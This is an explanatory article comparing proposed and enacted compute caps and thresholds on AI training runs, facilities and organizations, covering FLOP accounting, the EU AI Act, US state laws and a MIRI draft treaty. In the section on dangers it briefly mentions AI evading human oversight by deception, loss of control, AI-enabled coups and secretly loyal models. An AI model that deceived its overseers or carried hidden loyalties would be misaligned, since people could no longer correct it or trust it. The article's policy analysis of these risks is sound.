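# Compute caps on training runs, facilities and organizations compared

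## What compute is and what a cap can limit

Compute caps are legal limits on the computing power behind artificial intelligence. Developers build large AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialized chips. The number of operations behind a leading model has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). Compute is expensive and measurable, which makes it attractive to lawmakers as something to limit. Some proposals would limit the operations that go into one model, some the chips or network links at one site, and some the compute one organization holds. A developer can stay within one of these limits while going far past another, so the choice among them depends on the danger lawmakers want to prevent.

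### Chips, operations and speed

"Compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation a task uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled. The hardware consists mainly of graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar processors, along with the memory chips that store the numbers they work on. The links between chips, called the interconnect, carry data from one to another, and their capacity is called bandwidth.

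Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single calculation, such as a multiplication or addition, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (19 followed by 19 zeros).

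Fleets mix chips of different ages and makers, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100, a later NVIDIA chip, performs 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic (each number takes up 16 binary digits), so an A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100. The conversion depends on the arithmetic used, and the H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The research group Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed as its yardstick, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch's counts of H100-equivalents are still a fair guide to the size of a fleet, but converting them into FLOP/s requires the speed for the right type of arithmetic.

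### From chips to operations

One formula connects the hardware to the total. In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) writes it as

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The Commission applies it to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At half of peak speed, that comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same GPU-hours could mean a thousand chips for about two weeks or a hundred chips for five months. The total would not change, though one developer would need ten times the hardware of the other.

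Utilization (U) is the hardest term for an outsider to know. Chips sit idle while data arrives from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilization for language models between 20 and 60 percent, so the number of operations the same chips deliver in the same time can vary threefold. It puts the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent.

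A second method needs no information about hardware. For a standard language model, C is approximately 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. Running the model forward over a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. Someone can therefore estimate a model's training total without knowing where the chips were or who owned them.

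The total number of operations is distinct from the other two quantities that a cap might limit. Suppose an organization holds 100,000 H100s and runs all of them for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed. It can arrange the operations in several ways, but the total is about 3.1 × 10^26 in every case.

| Arrangement | Stock: chips held | Speed: peak of the largest site | Total: operations in the largest run |
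|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one training run | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One site, ten runs side by side | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Four equal sites, one run at each | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The stock is the same in all three rows. Splitting the work into ten runs cuts the largest total by a factor of ten but doesn't change the site's speed, while spreading the chips over four sites cuts both. Only the last column depends on time. If the organization stopped the single large run after 30 days, the total would fall to about 1.0 × 10^26.

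### What developers use compute for

Training sets a model's parameters. It begins with pre-training, a long phase on a broad body of data, and continues with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Research experiments are the trial runs, tests of new methods and abandoned models that precede a large run. Inference is running a trained model, for customers or inside the company. A single request takes very little compute compared with training, but requests from hundreds of millions of users can add up to many times the training total.

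The final training run, which most people picture when they hear of a compute limit, uses a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final runs of released models. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat larger because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The figures also exclude inference. By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

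Legal definitions of training compute can leave much of this out. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute that generates private synthetic training data, including samples they later discard, but they need not count exploratory research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The official total for a model may be a small fraction of the compute its developer used to work out how to build it.

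### The kinds of cap

With these quantities in hand, the caps are easy to define.

- A run cap is a legal maximum on the total FLOP that a developer may use to train one model.
- A facility cap is a legal maximum on the chips, speed, memory, power or network links of one site or connected cluster.
- An entity cap is a legal maximum on the total compute that one organization owns or controls, either as an amount or as a share of some larger total.

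An allocation cap limits the share of an organization's compute that can go to a given use, such as research into stronger models.

The literature does not always follow these distinctions. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the terms "FLOP caps" and "hardware caps". Its hardware cap is an entity cap that limits the combined speed of the chips an actor may own and use. Its FLOP cap limits everything an actor computes in a period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, whereas a run cap starts afresh with each model. In practice, such a budget comes close to a limit on hardware, because a single H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed uses up 10^21 FLOP in about a month. A run cap has no such equivalent in chips, because a developer with few chips can reach the same total by running them for longer.

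The entity cap is especially complicated because a company can use chips it does not own. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic to 1.19 million. Both companies rent nearly all of this compute. Epoch AI also estimates that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that date, so a limit on owned chips would affect them first.

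### A cap and a reporting threshold

Every cap defined above is a hard limit, and activity beyond it is illegal. A developer that exceeds a reporting threshold may go ahead but must report, test or submit to review. Laws and proposals often state both kinds of rule in the same units, so the two are easy to confuse.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contained two thresholds but no cap. One, for models, applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". They had to tell the US government about their training activities, who held the finished parameters and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on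 biological sequence data.

The other threshold applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The cluster's machines had to be in one data center and "transitively connected" by links faster than 100 Gbit/s, and the cluster had to have a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them through others. The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Heim and Koessler point out that owners had to report a cluster merely because they possessed it, and that they could use it to run models as well as to train them.

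About 101,000 H100s have a combined speed of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and half as many reach it in 8-bit. The order did not specify which precision to use. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of exactly that speed would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster half as fast would need 58 days, and its operator would have had to report the model but not the cluster. Someone who used a cluster faster than 10^20 FLOP/s only for inference would have had to report the cluster but no model.

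Neither threshold was a cap, so a company could have trained a model with 10^27 operations on a cluster ten times the reportable size as long as it filed its reports. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

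Heim and Koessler defend thresholds of this sort as an "initial filter". Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before a run begins, but it is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. They conclude that regulators should use it to decide which models to examine, but generally should not rely on it alone to decide which safeguards a developer must finally adopt. That reasoning makes a hard cap harder to justify than a threshold. A threshold set too low creates paperwork for some developers of harmless models, while a cap set too low bans those models and a cap set too high permits dangerous ones without further review.

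### Two dangers

Catastrophic training risk is the risk that training produces a model able to cause mass harm, through misuse or loss of human control. The White House order listed the relevant abilities as helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human oversight by deception. For example, a company might train a larger model for ordinary commercial reasons and produce one that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, whether or not the company discovers this. Developers cannot predict such abilities from the size of a training run. Early versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers, though that may be the right way to score a model's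 ability to help someone make a pathogen.

Accumulation of power is the danger that one company, state or small group gains so much AI capacity that others can no longer check it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes an extreme case, in which the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military official seizes power using AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Its risk factors include exclusive access, where only a few people can use such systems, and an AI workforce loyal only to its leaders. In such a case the AI may work exactly as its operators intend.

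Either danger can arise without the other because they depend on different quantities. A hundred H100s at 40 percent utilization could reach the order's 10^23 threshold for biological models in a month, but owning that many chips would not let anyone dominate others. Even a run of 10^26 operations, spread over 90 days, needs only about 32,500 H100s at that utilization, or roughly 2 percent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Conversely, a company could keep every training run small but buy or rent most of the world's chips and use them to run vast numbers of copies of a model that regulators had found safe. Its power would come from the number of copies and from rivals' inability to match it.

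They also overlap, since a large run that yields a much stronger model may both widen its owner's lead and create a hazard for everyone else. Forethought's third risk factor is a secret loyalty in a model that other people come to rely on, and training is one stage at which a developer could introduce it.

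## A ceiling on the operations in one training run

To work as law, a run cap needs a numerical limit, a list of the operations that count towards it, and a way to tell where one run ends and the next begins. Most proposals give the limit and leave the rest to a later technical standard. The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on extreme risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", and its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This definition covers both a student adjusting a small model on a laptop and a company building one of the world's strongest models, so only the numerical limit separates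 the two.

### The proposed caps

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include a hard cap on operations. The four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, which sets out its limits in the chapter *How to not build AGI*.

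| Proposal | Hard cap, in FLOP | H100s that reach it in 90 days | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 325 | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3,250 | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 325,000 | Licence from 10^25 |
| Aguirre | 10^27, including inference | 325,000 | Reporting from 10^25 |

The chip counts assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed. Miotti and Aguirre pair the cap with a limit on computing speed.

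The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, largely because the proposals have different aims. The MIRI draft would hold new models below the best of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft's cap, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025. People could keep using those models. No treaty could recall many of them, because anyone can download their parameters. A treaty could still stop large modifications, which is the purpose of the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Aguirre, by contrast, wants a "hard backstop" against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent human-level AI that could cause serious disruption.

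The lower tier in the MIRI draft starts at 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size takes 16 H100s about a week, in 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. Above it, a developer must hand over its code and data before starting, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing, and the code may use only techniques on an approved list. This cap is the strictest of the four, but the treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

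### Thresholds already in law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have adopted thresholds for reporting and review, but none of these laws limits the size of a run.

| Law | Threshold, in FLOP | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Since August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force, enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 1, 2027 |
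| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 1, 2027 |

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version, which closely tracks California's law, in March 2026. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. According to the same article, a recent federal order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models that gives no compute figure and leaves the definition of such models to the director of the National Security Agency.

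More models exceed fixed thresholds each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, including two above 10^26. They forecast between 103 and 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. This growth would mean more work for a regulator who reads reports, but under the cap proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, every new model in the larger group would be illegal.

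Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Such a threshold suits a reporting rule but would not work as a cap, because the limit would rise with the runs it was supposed to restrain.

### The case for counting operations

The argument for a run cap has three premises: training compute predicts a model's capabilities, those capabilities predict how dangerous it is, and a developer can estimate the compute before training starts. If all three hold, a government can prevent a dangerous model without waiting to test it. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in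 our example international AI agreement* adds that once a dangerous system exists, it may be impossible to contain.

### Does compute predict capability?

Training compute predicts a model's performance fairly well when the method and the quality of the data are fixed. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as pre-training compute grows, and companies use such "scaling laws" to forecast a large model's error from small trials. MIRI points out that this error matters little in itself, so a forecaster still has to connect it to useful or dangerous abilities. The laws also assume fixed methods and data, but in practice both improve quickly.

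Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. MIRI says that more recent data point to a much faster trend. Even at the slower rate, in a little over four years a developer could stay within a cap of 10^24 operations and train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. At tenfold a year, this would take two years. Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone (the design behind modern language models) with a 7.2-fold saving, or nearly two years of average progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such jump.

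The kind of training matters too. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training took up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI in an article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Developers have since added reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI probably built o1-high on GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest tier of a mathematics test. Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on further pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Some of the gain comes from o1's longer reasoning when it answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised its R1-Zero model's score on a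 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

Such additions would make little difference under a cap on total compute. Kumar and Manning list GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and another 10 percent brings it only to 4.2 × 10^25, far below a cap of 10^27. The MIRI draft separately limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. To stay within that limit, OpenAI would have had to turn GPT-4o into o1 with less than 0.3 percent extra compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning would have exceeded it about sixfold. A separate limit on post-training therefore answers this objection better than a lower limit on the total, although it too becomes less effective as developers find more efficient ways to train models to reason.

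A model can become more capable after training by thinking for longer, running code or searching the web, and none of this adds to the training total. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made its Claude model a much stronger programmer by building tools around it, in a product called Claude Code. Aguirre tries to cover such gains by capping all the compute "going into any AI model output", but the extra operations would rarely matter. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^18 operations to write a million tokens, which is one part in 500 million of the 10^27 limit. Aguirre's accompanying limit on speed is more likely to restrain long reasoning.

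The first premise is therefore sound for comparing models that developers build in the same way at the same time, but it is a weak basis for forecasting what a given number of operations will yield several years from now.

### Does capability predict danger?

A cap on training compute can ban harmless models. The European Commission's guidelines describe systems that use 10^24 FLOP but only play chess, sharpen images or forecast the weather, and the Commission does not treat them as general-purpose AI. A cap of 10^24 FLOP without exemptions would ban slightly larger versions of all three. A cap can also miss small models that are dangerous in a narrow field, which is why the White House order of 2023 set a much lower threshold for biological models.

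A model's risk also depends on what people allow it to do. Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high capability, autonomy and generality. On this view, a highly capable system that only answers questions poses less risk than an equally capable one that acts by itself, although both may have used the same amount of training compute.

EU law has procedures for correcting cases that its compute threshold misclassifies. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, but the developer bears the burden of proof, and safeguards it has added to the model do not count as grounds for an exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A hard cap could include similar procedures, but each exemption would bring back the case-by-case judgment that a simple number was meant to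 avoid.

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. This is a reason to set a low cap, but it doesn't show how low the cap must be. MIRI also accepts that a cap set too low would forfeit a great deal of value, so the case for a very low cap depends on how likely and how bad one thinks a catastrophe would be.

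### Can anyone count the operations in advance?

This is the strongest of the three premises. Developers book chips and plan budgets months ahead, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, they must track the compute they use throughout the model's life, because later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning may push the total above that threshold.

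A cap demands more precision than a notification requirement. Given the Commission's 30 percent margin of error, a training run reported at 9 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over a 10^25 limit. That error does little harm if it only makes a notice to a regulator late, but if exceeding the limit is a crime, a cautious developer has to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^24. Regulators could reduce this margin by metering the chips. Aguirre describes hardware that would perform only a licensed number of operations before it needed new permission.

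### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Algorithmic progress erodes run caps, and the simplest remedy their defenders offer is to lower the cap over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a regulator would have to cut a cap of 10^25 FLOP to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 3.7 × 10^23 after three to hold capability at the level 10^25 FLOP produces today. Over the three years, the number of H100s needed to reach the limit in 90 days would fall from 3,250 to about 120.

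A lower cap is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner makes no effort to hide them, mainly by their power use and cooling equipment, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. A run of 10^25 operations already fits in a smaller site. A lower cap also faces a political obstacle. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the cap at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China could each veto approval, so either could restore the higher cap.

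Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that would make training more efficient or open new routes to superintelligence. They call it controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that if only compute is limited, better methods will keep raising capability until ordinary home computers become dangerous. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that runs above 10^22 operations used no newly invented technique. Barnett's work examines how far limits on compute would slow this research by themselves.

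If the ban held, the first premise would be much sounder, because compute predicts capability best when methods don't change. But the run cap would then be one part of a much more intrusive system. Aguirre's plan doesn't rely on such a general ban. Aguirre accepts that compute caps may need tightening or may lose their relevance as methods improve, so on this view a cap mainly gains time.

### Where one run ends and the next begins

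Suppose the law caps a training run at 10^25 FLOP, and a company that has pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP wants to use another 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is legal if each stage counts as a separate run, but not if the stages are added together, because the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the cap.

The Commission adds up the operations from successive rounds of training. Its guidelines treat the large pre-training run and everything the same provider does to the model afterwards as part of one model's life. California's SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes. The MIRI draft gives post-training its own limit, but neither its definitions nor its article on training specifies whether successive rounds on one model count together. On a literal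 reading, ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 operations would each stay within the limit of 10^23, although inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones.

If a second company does the fine-tuning, the EU guidelines' threshold for treating it as the provider of a new model is a third of the original training compute. In the example, 2 × 10^24 operations is only 22 percent of the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the original compute rapidly changed what a model could do. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly.

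**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. If that ratio held for large models, which is far from certain, a company could transfer most of the ability of a model trained with 10^26 operations in a run of 3 × 10^24. The Commission does not count the teacher's training towards the student's total. Under the MIRI draft, the teacher's training is a separate run, and a teacher that existed before the treaty would remain legal to use. Inspectors could still find the teacher's outputs when reviewing the student's training data. JD Supra reports that New York's original RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

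A cap must also settle whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on text written by GPT-4o, and according to Epoch AI, generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as the pre-training budget. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data would count this compute, but it excludes public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. The MIRI draft has no explicit rule on synthetic data, and its definition of a run covers only the process that adjusts parameters.

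In **reinforcement learning**, the model generates many attempts during training, and a program or a second model scores them. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to capability, including the compute used to generate these attempts, but it excludes the compute used to train the "reward model" that scores them. Epoch AI considers this a serious omission because the quality of the scoring largely determines what the model learns.

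**A chain of models** shows the weakness of all these rules. Suppose the company trains model A with 9 × 10^24 operations, uses A to write and filter the data for model B, trains B with almost as many, and repeats the process three more times. No run exceeds 10^25 operations, but producing the fifth model takes about 4.5 × 10^25 in total. If B started from A's parameters, the Commission's method would add A's total to B's, which would put B over the limit. If B learned only from A's outputs, the count would include the operations used to generate private data but not those used to train A. It is uncertain how much each model would improve on the last, but the legal limit would never stop the company from continuing the chain.

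**Number formats** also affect the count. If the law counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, a company could double its permitted operations by switching to that format. The Commission prevents this by counting every operation once, whatever its format. The MIRI draft uses either the raw count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full and a 32-bit one counts double. Under either rule, a company that switches its H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the cap in half the time, but the cap stays the same.

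The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has published its own counting rules in *Measuring Training Compute*. They treat number formats the same way as the Commission's rules, and they also exclude calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. They are more lenient than the Commission's rules on abandoned work and multiple versions of a model.

| Item | MIRI draft | European Commission | SB 53 | Frontier Model Forum |
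|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Separate limit of 10^23 | Added to the total if the same provider does it | Added to the total | Developer reports only the best version in a set period, such as six months |
| Training of a teacher model | A separate run | Left out | No rule | No rule |
| Private synthetic data | No express rule | Counted, including rejected samples | No rule | No rule |
| Abandoned work | No express rule | Failed experiments left out | No rule | Discarded branches left out |
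| One 8-bit operation | Counts as one | Counts as one | Counts as one | Counts as one |
| One 32-bit operation | Counts as two | Counts as one | Counts as one | Counts as one |

The Commission, California and the Forum wrote or recommended these rules for thresholds, where an omission means that a regulator may overlook a model. Under a hard cap, the same omissions would give developers a strong reason to move work into whatever the law does not count. A cap would therefore need wider counting rules than any of the three provides, and they would have to explicitly cover teachers and chains. Wider rules would give inspectors more records to trace and make it harder for a developer to know the total in advance.

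### Runs, copies and chips

Even with perfect counting rules, a run cap limits the operations used to train each model, but not how many models a company trains. A company with 1.74 million H100s, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, could complete roughly 5,300 runs of 10^24 operations every 90 days, or five of 10^27. The MIRI draft treaty's monitoring rules would require approval for each of these runs, but the treaty sets no maximum number.

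The cap also doesn't limit how many copies of a model can run at once. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, would be legal under either of the caps at 10^27. Producing one token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. At a tenth of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could run the equivalent of about 240,000 copies, each writing 50 tokens a second. Ten times as many chips could run 2.4 million copies without adding to the model's training total.

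A cap on one training run also does not limit how many chips a company can own. A company with 325,000 H100s needs 90 days to reach a cap of 10^27 operations. At the same utilization, a company with 3.25 million could reach it in nine days and use the rest of the quarter to run experiments, serve customers or train another model.

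## A ceiling on the chips in one facility or the links between them

Unlike a run cap, a facility cap limits how fast one site or connected cluster can compute. If no cluster may exceed a certain speed, a developer cannot shorten a run by adding chips beyond that limit, and others have more time to notice the run and respond. But even a slow cluster can reach any total amount of compute if it runs for long enough, and a company can own many clusters that each stay within the limit.

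### What to measure

The simplest version limits the number of chips at a site. Inspectors can count chips, but the same number of chips provides more computing power whenever the owner upgrades. NVIDIA's B200, a successor to the H100, is a little over twice as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a site that replaced 10,000 H100s with 10,000 B200s would more than double its speed.

A limit on total speed avoids this problem, provided the law settles which number format counts. The MIRI draft treaty uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure that comes out almost the same in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues define it as

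TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula has a 2 in it because each step consists of a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but the bit length is half as large, so the product hardly changes.

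A cluster's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB. An H100 has 80 GB, so a cluster needs at least 11 of them to run the model at that precision. Chips that are equally fast can have different amounts of memory. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB.

Electric power is easier to observe from outside, but it is only a rough measure of computing speed because newer chips do more computing per watt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s draw about 71 megawatts. B200s reach the same speed with about 44 megawatts. A limit in megawatts would therefore allow more computing with each new generation of chips.

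A limit on interconnect bandwidth restricts how quickly chips can exchange data, which makes it hard for many of them to train one model together. It does not limit the number of chips or their speed.

### The covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft combines several of these measures in its definition of a "covered chip cluster", the group of chips it regulates. A group must pass both a size test and a connection test. It passes the size test if its chips together exceed 16 H100s in speed (15,824 trillion FLOP/s) or in memory (1,280 GB). It passes the connection test if the chips are in the same place, the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or the chips are networked to perform workloads together.

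The White House order of 2023 was much narrower and counted only machines within one data center. A company would not have had to report a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster if it had put half of it in a second data center. The MIRI draft would still count the two halves as one cluster if a fast link connected them.

A few cases show where the line falls.

| Case | More than 16 H100s? | Connected? | Covered? |
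|---|---|---|---|
| Two eight-chip H100 servers in one room | No, exactly 16 | Same place | No |
| Three such servers in one building | Yes, 24 | Same place | Yes |
| Ten H200s in one rack | Yes, in memory | Same place | Yes |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers in three cities, with no links | Yes, 24 | No | No |
| The same three servers, training one model together | Yes, 24 | Working together | Yes |
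| An internet café with 48 high-end gaming cards | Yes, just over in speed | Same place | Yes |

The café is an awkward case. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly to spare hobbyists, since that many cost around $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own them. They picked 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023) lists the RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 330 trillion FLOP/s, so 48 of them reach 15,840 trillion, about the same as 16 H100s. At the launch price of about $1,600 each, they would cost roughly $77,000. The draft treaty doesn't clearly separate AI chips from other chips. Owners must declare any hardware they could configure to train or run AI if there is enough of it in one place. The treaty's technical body could presumably exempt cafés, but it would first have to decide which other facilities are similar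 enough to exempt.

The limit of 16 applies only to undeclared clusters. Owners may keep larger clusters if they declare them and accept monitoring. Governments would have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared facilities, and would then update a register of the chips every 90 days. The draft does not limit the size of a declared facility, so a site with a million H100s could keep operating, but only for permitted work.

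The draft would make many facilities larger. It bars countries from spreading their chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, and it lets the technical body order further consolidation. Someone with a few dozen H100s might have to move them into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A strict facility cap would have the opposite effect, because an owner with more chips than were allowed at one site would have to spread them over several. A government that wanted both few sites and small ones would have to reduce the total number of chips.

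The limit of 16 H100s would be hard to maintain because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the largest safe unmonitored cluster shrinks as fast as algorithms improve, or about threefold a year. The limit would fall to about five H100s after one year and less than two after two years. After three years it would be 0.6 of an H100, or about two of the gaming cards in the café. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent this decline.

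### Two limits on speed

The other two proposals set much higher limits. Miotti and colleagues propose a strict limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, the combined speed of about 10,100 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. Aguirre proposes 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s. Both proposals cap a training run at 10^27 operations, so a developer could reach that cap ten times as fast under Aguirre's limit.

Aguirre's limit, however, applies to running models. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define an "Inference Compute Rate" as the compute used to produce a model's next output, divided by the time since the previous one. For a single model working steadily, this is roughly the speed of the cluster that runs it. A cluster that is only training a model produces no such outputs, so the limit, read literally, would let a company train at 10^21 FLOP/s, reach 10^27 operations in 12 days at full use, and then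 run the finished model on a tenth of the chips.

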